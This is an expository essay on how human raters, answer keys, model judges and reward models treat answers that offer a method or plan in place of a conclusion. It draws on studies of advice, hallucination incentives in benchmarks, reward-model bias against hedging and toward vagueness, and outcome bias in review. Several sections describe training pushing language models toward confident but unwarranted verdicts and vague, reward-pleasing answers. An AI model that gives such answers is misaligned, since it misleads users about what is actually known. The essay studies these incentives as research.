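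*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecasts. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty.

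Gaertig and Simmons thus distinguish between an adviser who sounds unsure and advice that is itself uncertain. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think daily use weakens pupils' work" draws attention to their own lack of knowledge. One who says "There is a 60% chance that daily use weakens pupils' work" describes the state of the evidence and sounds sure of the figure. Both admit that the conclusion could be wrong, but the second does so more precisely. A combined answer can therefore give an honest probability without sounding unsure.

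This result seems to conflict with Price and Stone's, since both involve advisers who give probabilities. One difference is that Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, so the more cautious adviser also seemed less informed. Their result suggests that a chatbot might still gain votes by replacing an honest 60% with 90%. People may accept probabilities in general and still favour the adviser who gives the more extreme one.

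Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure of a diagnosis. In *Patient Perceptions on How Physicians Communicate Diagnostic Uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and colleagues, 2018), 71 parents read about a doctor's visit with a sick child. Depending on the version, the doctor said outright that they were unsure of the diagnosis, listed several possible diagnoses, or named the most likely ones. Parents had less trust in the doctor who admitted being unsure, rated that doctor as less competent, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. The other two doctors did about equally well.

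The study had only about 24 parents in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between listing possibilities and naming the most likely one. Still, the list gives some reason to expect that people will accept method answers, because it shows that the doctor knows what could be wrong without giving a single conclusion. A good method answer shows similar knowledge by stating which findings would point to which conclusion. The tutor plan does this with its thresholds, and the chatbot never mentions being unsure in it.

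Kassirer and colleagues' results suggest a limit to how much sounding sure can help. Their advisers weren't timid, but people still found them less helpful when they left the choice open. In the raffle experiment, both experts admitted that nobody could say which raffle was better, yet people who found the choice hard valued the expert more if he or she then recommended one. Sounding sure protects an adviser's reputation for competence, but people also want help with the decision. Gaertig and Simmons's uncertain advisers had at least given a forecast.

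People may also favour a verdict because they already agree with it. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, by Jaquiery and Yeung, summarises earlier research showing that people are influenced more by advisers who are accurate, but also by those who share their initial opinion. A rater who already suspects that AI tutors are harmful may enjoy reading "Yes, they are", whereas a plan for finding out neither confirms nor contradicts the suspicion. To separate a preference for agreement from a preference for verdicts, an experimenter should first ask raters what they believe, then compare each method answer with a "yes" for some raters and a "no" for others.

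### When the better method feels worse

Few of these studies measured whether the advice people preferred helped them more. A teaching experiment made the equivalent comparison. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes where they worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both groups had the same content and handouts, and the instructors did not try to persuade students that either method was better.

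After class, the students who had worked on problems scored higher on a test than those who had heard a lecture, but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues believe that these students mistook the extra mental effort for a sign of poor learning, while the others overestimated how much they had absorbed because a smooth lecture was easier to follow. A university that relied on students' ratings could choose the less effective way to teach.

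Someone reading an answer that offers a method may make the same mistake. A verdict such as "Yes, because the tutor does their thinking" takes a few seconds to understand and leaves readers feeling that they have learned something. A trial design is harder to follow and may leave them more aware of what they don't know, even if it has taught them more about how to answer the question. Readers who rate quickly would then favour the verdict because it felt more informative.

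The comparison is weakened by the fact that the students who struggled with the physics problems soon heard the correct solutions. Part of what they learned may have come from comparing these with their own attempts, and the head teacher can't make such a comparison until a trial has produced results. Cao and colleagues' experiment with hints is further evidence that effort doesn't always help. The feeling that an answer is hard work doesn't reliably show whether the answer is good or bad.

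## How answer keys, model judges and reward models score an answer without a conclusion

People read only a small share of the answers a model writes during training and testing. Answer keys, model judges and reward models score the rest. An answer key, the simplest of these graders, gives no credit to an answer that offers a method instead of a verdict.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a test gives 1 point for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.2 points on average. An answer that gives only a method scores 0 because it doesn't match the key. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

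In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They also prove that in the earliest stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, it will make errors even if the text contains none. This happens with facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern the model can learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

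Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong tests discourage this. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one other answer must have some chance of being correct, and so an average score above 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes. The same is true of method answers, because they also always score 0.

This affects how models rank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

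Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Some are multiple-choice tests, with no room for a plan. Another, SWE-bench, runs a program's tests on the model's code and records a pass or a fail. The exception is WildBench, where a model judge scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The judge is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An admission of ignorance could therefore score below an invented answer. A good trial design is arguably more helpful than an admission of ignorance, but the instructions leave that to the judge.

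Kalai and colleagues doubt that special tests for hallucination can solve the problem, because developers care more about the mainstream tests that reward guessing. A new benchmark for research plans would face the same difficulty.

None of these answer keys can score the tutor question, since nobody knows the answer. But a model that has learned from thousands of exam questions that any conclusion scores better than none may carry that habit over and give the head teacher a conclusion too. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode, but they did not test whether the habit extends to open problems.

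### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model so in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the scores for guesses of different quality.

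| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty (L) | 20% guess | 60% guess | 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Some school and university entrance exams already deduct marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, and doing this in the mainstream tests. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model can lose points for assuming the wrong penalty if the test doesn't state it. Stating the penalty lets a good model guess when errors lose no points and hold back when they lose many. With the scoring rules stated, GPT-5-mini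 became more accurate than o4-mini.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who adopted the safeguard would drop in an ordinary accuracy ranking.

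A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points and an error earns 0, where t is the confidence threshold. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because guessing would earn 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0.75.

This makes honesty pay, but it gives a plan nothing extra. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, an answer's score is

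g + t × a

where g is 1 if the answer is correct and a is 1 if it is an abstention. The trial design for 120 schools states no conclusion, so g is 0. If the grader counts it as an abstention, it earns 0.75, exactly as much as "The answer is not known". If the grader doesn't, it earns 0, like a wrong answer. A model gains nothing by working out how many schools a trial needs.

The combined answer does even worse. If the grader marks its provisional conclusion, which has a 60% chance of being right, the answer earns 0.6 on average. Deleting the conclusion would raise this to 0.75, but the head teacher would lose the only part of the answer the school could use straight away. With the threshold at 50%, the model should keep the conclusion, but the plan still adds nothing to the score.

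Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories. They mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. A plan does more than signal uncertainty, so it would need its own credit. If an abstention earned 0.5 and a good plan another 0.2, a model should offer the plan unless it was more than 70% sure of a conclusion. But someone would have to decide which plans are good, because otherwise a stock phrase such as "more long-term research is needed" would also earn the extra 0.2.

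### Grading without a key

*UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that nobody has solved. Its automated graders, called validators, are meant only to rule out false answers, because proving an answer correct would be much harder. The paper warns that validators are often wrong when they have no known answers to rely on, though they can still save work for the people who review the answers afterwards.

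The researchers tested the validators' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from dozens of fields, because its answers are known. This can show whether a validator notices a wrong conclusion, but it is a poor guide to how the validator would treat an answer with no conclusion, because the exam gives credit only for the correct final answer.

A trial design would be hard for any grader of this kind to score. A grader that checks for false claims might find nothing to reject, since the design makes few factual claims, but one that checks for a correct solution should reject it because it doesn't solve the problem. Partial results raise the same difficulty. A proof that covers only some cases of a conjecture may be correct and valuable, yet a grader with two options has to label it a solution or a failure.

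### Model judges and words of doubt

A model judge can assess a plan on its merits, which an answer key cannot do, but researchers have mostly tested how such judges react to hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER, which includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer has three versions, one plain, one with words of certainty and one with words of doubt. Given the question, a reference answer and one version, the judge decided whether that version was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted the 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

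| Judge | Plain | Certain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4-turbo, accepted fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt, even though the judges had the reference answer. GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they expressed doubt, which suggests that doubt made it stricter overall without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

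In another part of the benchmark, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, this time without a reference. When both answers were worded plainly, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time. When only the correct answer was hedged, its accuracy fell to 88.3%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Hedging can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added words of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the hedges lowered GPT-4o's reward by about 1.6, more than four times its original lead of 0.35.

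People did not share this weakness. Nine people, three for each kind of wording, judged 100 of the factual answers. They were right 87.3% of the time when the wording was plain or certain and 87.0% when it was doubtful. They had the reference answers, unlike Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed most of the errors in assertive text. Knowing the answer seems to protect people from being swayed by tone, but they don't have that protection on an open problem.

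Model judges' sensitivity to wording may not disappear as models improve. In EMBER, whose judges date from 2023 and 2024, larger models were generally less sensitive. But in the slightly newer *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged and confident answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave the hedged answers lower average scores, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the widest gap, giving 2.44 to hedged answers and 3.74 to confident ones.

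The interview answers also differ in content. Asked about their greatest strength, the hesitant candidate says they enjoy "breaking down complex issues", while the confident one says they apply "efficient algorithms". An interviewer might reasonably prefer the second answer for its content, and might also consider confidence a qualification for the job.

Both tests concern hedges, and the tutor trial design contains none. But a judge that has a reference answer will probably still mark the design incorrect, because it doesn't give the answer. If developers choose judges by their performance on such tasks, they will select for judges that check for a conclusion.

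### Reward models and hedged answers

Reward models matter more than judges here because training pushes a model directly toward whatever they score highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. They compared the scores for "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using both right and wrong values of X.

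A reward model that can answer the question should score the plain correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one and the plain wrong one. The five models instead tended to give hedged answers lower scores whether the answer was right or wrong. On average, adding the hedge to the correct answer made them 22.6 percentage points less likely to choose it over a plain wrong answer.

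The table gives the results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Picks hedged right over plain wrong: before | After | Picks hedged wrong over plain wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.0% | 50.5% | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.9% | 78.2% | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 55.6% | 79.9% | 6.1% | 69.7% |
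| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.8% | 81.3% | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46.3% | 73.0% | 2.4% | 47.1% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, at the top of the ranking, scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one about 98% of the time. But on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time, even before the correction. So reward models don't always penalize hedging, and the penalty can depend on the questions as well as the model.

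The correction works on the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers from which it calculates the reward. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each answer's list h:

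h_new = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h points along p. If a list had two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedging direction were (0, 1), the corrected list would be (3, 0). The correction removes the hedging from what the reward model scores and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Finding the direction took between 500 and 1,172 questions per dataset, and the reward model needed no retraining.

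The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. A corrected model still scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one if it had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, but usually scored the hedged version higher if it had ranked them wrongly. The correction also worked on unfamiliar material. Among 257 RewardBench 2 pairs where it changed the model's choice, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty, with an average of 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale.

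Removing the hedging direction should raise the score of a method answer, such as a trial design, if the reward model represents it as a kind of hedging. If the model represents only the absence of a conclusion, the correction would change little, and a developer would have to look for a separate direction using pairs of answers, one giving a plan and the other a verdict.

Removing that direction could be risky, because a reward model should penalize a missing conclusion when someone asks for the capital of France. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without trade-offs such as less agreement with users who were right. They also warn that fixing one bias can redirect it into another. They could check their corrections only because their questions had known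 answers, so a developer who adjusted how a reward model scores plans on open problems would find it much harder to tell whether the new scores were better.

### Length and vagueness

A plan can lose reward for reasons unrelated to its missing conclusion. The sample trial design is much longer than the verdict, and reward models differ in how they score length. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems, which lengthened them from 171 words to 477 on average. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. The rate for DeBERTa, an older model, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the known preference for long answers, and most of these models ended up penalizing length. The trial design could therefore gain from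 its length under one reward model and lose under another.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, it compared the choices of people and reward models on 100 pairs of answers made to differ mainly in how much of the feature they showed. On average, a strong reward model favoured answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36 with its choice), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

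Four reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, much more often than people preferred it, and they disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs. Three models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. These results seem to contradict Fein and colleagues, because if graders mark answers down for uncertainty, we would expect them to mark vague answers down too.

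In this experiment, a vague answer is one that touches on many aspects of a topic without details. An answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, might confidently mention weight, body composition, health and well-being in one sentence. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 53" is doubtful but specific. A reward model can therefore favour confident, vague answers and penalize doubtful, specific ones without inconsistency.

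This bias puts a good method answer at a disadvantage, because such an answer is usually narrow. The trial design for the head teacher covers one experiment in detail. A chatbot could instead give an overview of pupils' ages, subjects, software design and teacher support, and never say what would settle the question. A reward model with this bias might score the overview higher, although it contains neither a verdict nor a usable plan.

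The human judgments are less certain for vagueness than for the other features. Because the questions were about research on language technology, three of the authors judged the answers themselves, knowing what the study was about. They agreed with one another more often than the hired raters did on any other feature. But the answers they judged weren't plans, and the vague ones came from a model prompted to sound comprehensive without giving enough detail.

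The authors reduced the bias by retraining the reward models with 1,000 extra pairs in which a vague answer lost. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 points. A developer could add pairs in which a sound plan beats a vague overview. Experts could label these pairs without knowing the answer to the question. Pairs that compare a plan with a verdict would be harder to label, because the label would depend on how likely the verdict was to be right.

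### How training can enlarge a small gap

Even a reward model that reproduces people's choices exactly can lead to a model that behaves very differently from what those choices suggest. During reinforcement learning, developers typically train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without this term, a model could learn to produce strange text that happens to earn a high reward.

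Consider a model that can give only two answers to a question, a verdict with probability v and a method answer with probability 1 − v. Let v₀ be the verdict's probability before training and d its lead in reward. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

vd − β[v ln(v/v₀) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − v₀))]

If v rises slightly, the reward part grows at the rate d, while the penalty grows at the rate

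β[ln(v/v₀) − ln((1 − v)/(1 − v₀))]

At the best value of v these rates are equal. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

v/(1 − v) = v₀/(1 − v₀) × e^(d/β)

The left-hand side is the odds of a verdict after training, so training multiplies the original odds by e^(d/β). This factor is very large when β is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that method answers faced the same 43% to 57% split as uncertain or deflecting answers in HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.282. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a verdict by e^2.82, or about 17. The table shows the effect on a model that originally gives each answer half the time.

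| β | Odds of a verdict multiply by | Share of method answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 5.6% |
| 0.05 | 280 | 0.4% |

When β is 1, the trained model gives method answers as often as raters chose them, which was 43% of the time. When β is 0.1, it gives them roughly once in 18 answers. If the model had given method answers only 10% of the time before training, it would end up giving them less than 1% of the time at this lower β.

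This can happen even if the raters are right. Perhaps 43% of the askers would be better off with a plan, but if the reward model can't identify them from the prompt, training will give nearly all of them a verdict. If the reward model could distinguish a ministry planning a national programme from a head teacher with one school, it could assign different gaps to the two prompts, and the calculation would then apply to each separately.

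Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. The effect of a β of 0.1 depends on the reward model's scale, which varies between models. In Fein and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, preferred answers outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.68 with Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.81 with AllenAI-Llama-8B, though both models ranked answers fairly accurately. Developers may also rescale rewards before using them. Halving every reward would reduce the factor of 17 to about 4.

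The formula also describes the result of perfect optimisation, but developers usually stop training earlier. The model learns from answers it produces during training, so a type of answer it almost never gives will have little influence. The model may also receive other training, including right-or-wrong rewards on maths and code, which can strengthen or weaken its habit of giving a conclusion.

A real model can write many different verdicts and method answers, and their rewards vary. Suppose every verdict scores 0, nine in ten method answers score −0.37, and the rest score +0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, method answers still win 43% of comparisons with verdicts. But with β at 0.1, training favours the highest-scoring answers so strongly that the odds of a method answer increase about fifteenfold. The model would come to write mostly method answers, all of the kind that this reward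 model scores highly. Those answers might have the soundest trial designs, or just the most lists and jargon.

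## Institutions that judge the method before the result is known

Graders can't reward good plans unless they can recognise them before anyone has carried them out. Journals and funding agencies regularly ask scientists to do this. People tend to find advisers less helpful when they give no recommendation, but some journals promise to publish a study based on its question and methods alone. They do so partly because reviewers find it hard to judge a method fairly once they know the result.

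### The same decision with a different result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome is no evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a list of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

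The physician knew the same facts and took the same risk in both versions, so the ratings should have been equal. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this part of the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

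| Who decided | Success, 1988 | Failure, 1988 | Success, 2023 | Failure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The 2023 gap for the physician is large, about 1.1 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues had first quizzed participants on the details, including whether the operation succeeded. They acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the result and enlarged the effect.

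Telling graders to ignore the result may not be enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated the successes higher. In the replication, only 44 people thought the outcome should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 versus 0.96).

A result can be fair evidence of a plan's quality when the grader lacks other information. Suppose half of a model's plans are sound and lead to the right conclusion 85% of the time, while the other half are flawed and lead to it 55% of the time. If a grader can't tell them apart, a right conclusion should raise the chance that the plan was sound from 50% to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.55), or 61%. If the grader can already see that the plan is sound, the result should not change the grader's judgment of it.

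Outcome bias matters most when developers test graders on questions that researchers have since answered. Now that a model has found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a plan to look for one seems wise and a plan to prove the conjecture seems a waste of time. A grader who scores the two plans today may reward the first for a result that nobody knew while the question was open.

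Baron and Hershey also tested decisions about whether to look for evidence, which are closer to method answers. In their second experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, her chance of cancer would be

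(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

No result could justify immediate treatment, so the X-ray has no value as information, and it has costs and dangers. Yet on a scale from −30 to 30, students rated a physician who ordered it 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They rated a physician who did not order it −1.0 and −9.3, respectively. Ordering the X-ray raised the ratings by about 20 points, while the outcome changed them by 6 to 8.

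These students overrated an investigation that could not help, whereas method answers would suffer if raters underrated investigation. But the alternative to the X-ray was to do nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how the students would have compared the X-ray with a verdict.

### Accepting a paper before its results exist

Outcome bias also seems to affect scientific reviewers. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers two versions of an invented paper, identical except for the results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publication when the results supported the hypothesis.

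Registered reports are a type of article designed to prevent this. As Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and plan of analysis before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Reviewers check this once the study is finished, but they cannot reopen the debate about the methods.

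In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed judging research by its procedures alone. A parapsychology journal published registered reports from 1976 to 1992, but mainstream journals began to offer them only in 2013. More than 300 now do, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

Registered reports show that experts can give full credit to work that does not yet have a conclusion, and the plan that reviewers approve resembles an answer that offers a method. But the researchers who submit a plan intend to carry it out themselves, and reviewers don't have to choose between the plan and somebody else's verdict.

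*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

One explanation is that ordinary journals favour positive results, so authors leave out negative ones or rewrite their hypotheses to fit the data. Chambers and Tzavella give two others. Authors may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, since the journal will publish the results either way, and the format may attract authors who already take care to report negative results.

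The two samples also differed in other ways. O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. The registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses.

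*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which found smaller gaps of 64% versus 79% and 48% versus 66%. Both combined registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, in which researchers record a plan in advance but get no promise of publication, so neither can isolate the effect of early acceptance.

A lower share of positive results doesn't show that the research is better. To test quality more directly, Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), each researcher read a registered report and a matched paper in stages. They rated both on eight criteria after reading the introduction and methods, seven more after the results, and a final four after the title and abstract.

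Registered reports averaged higher ratings on all 19 criteria. They did much better on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality, but the difference in novelty was small enough to be due to chance. Chambers and Tzavella add that the pattern held among reviewers who were sceptical or neutral about the format. The Center promotes registered reports and one of its directors helped lead the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

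Self-selection is a problem here too. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which helps to rule out that the format attracts better researchers. But a researcher could still choose the format for their most carefully planned projects. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) proposes a randomised trial, which would remove this problem.

Early review could also improve the research, because reviewers can point out a flaw while researchers can still fix it. A chatbot can revise a trial design in seconds, so a grader's comments on a plan may be more useful than the score.

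A good plan is useful only if people follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies, of which only 15 had kept fully to their plans. A grader who estimates the chance that a plan will lead to the right conclusion should therefore allow for deviations from it. Registered reports address this problem in their final review, when reviewers following the *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask whether the data passed quality checks that the journal approved in advance and that do not depend on the result. In the tutor trial, one such check would be whether pupils used the tutor every day, according to the log.

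### Rewarding the process or the result

Employers also have to decide whether to judge people by their methods or their results. Process accountability holds people responsible for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability for how it turned out. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that show the benefits of process accountability, but argue that this research has blind spots.

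Task complexity limits the benefit of holding people accountable for their process. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people who were accountable for their process made better judgments on simple tasks, where they could weigh each clue separately, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on others.

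In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of accountability on questions that nobody could answer yet, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Over ten months, more than a thousand forecasters worked on up to 137 questions. The researchers gave them all the same training, then randomly assigned them to be scored on their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of the two.

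Half of the process score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as making frequent forecasts and linking to sources. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated each written explanation.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

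| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

A forecaster who always gave about a 63% chance to what turned out to be true would score 0.28, and one who always gave it about 59% would score 0.33. The difference is moderate, but it grew during the tournament.

The trouble seems to have come from rewarding people for using the recommended techniques, and probably not from the techniques themselves, since forecasters who used more of them tended to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who have to justify their process keep to standard practice, which protects them from criticism but discourages them from trying other strategies when conditions change. Forecasters who were held accountable for their process also had to wait until the end of the season for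 their accuracy scores, so slower feedback may explain part of the difference.

One clear benefit of process accountability was that it led forecasters to share knowledge more effectively, so people who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts. This matters for answers that offer a method, because their purpose is to help someone else find the truth.

Accountability of either kind generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse, according to *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017).

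The forecasters' questions had answers within months, so the researchers could score accuracy during the tournament. Nobody can score the accuracy of answers to the tutor question until a trial has finished, so until then graders can judge only the process. They should still avoid measures like the number of links. Link counts may identify good forecasters when nobody is trying to increase them, but a model trained on them could learn to add links without doing better research.

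### Do experts agree about plans?

Grant reviewers judge proposals before there are any results to sway them, yet they often disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They examined 43 reviewers' scores and written comments on 25 proposals and found no agreement about the proposals' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research it described.

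A member of the team, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), says that each reviewer scored consistently but that reviewers converted the number of weaknesses into a score in different ways. One reviewer might treat three weaknesses as minor while another treated them as a reason to reject the proposal. But the written comments showed no agreement either, so a common scoring scale would solve only part of the problem.

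These proposals were also unusually hard to tell apart. The NIH had eventually funded all of them, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Experts might agree more about which plans are bad than about which good plan is best, but agreement was also low when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, only half of which had been funded.

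Even reviewers who agree can be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that review scores poorly predicted how much a project later produced. This test has a similar limitation, because only funded projects have output to measure.

Reviewers may also share a bias against novel ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2014), Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to those closest to their own expertise. The lower scores may be partly justified, since novel research often fails and specialists can spot flaws that others miss. But a panel that marks down every unfamiliar idea will sometimes reject proposals that would have succeeded.

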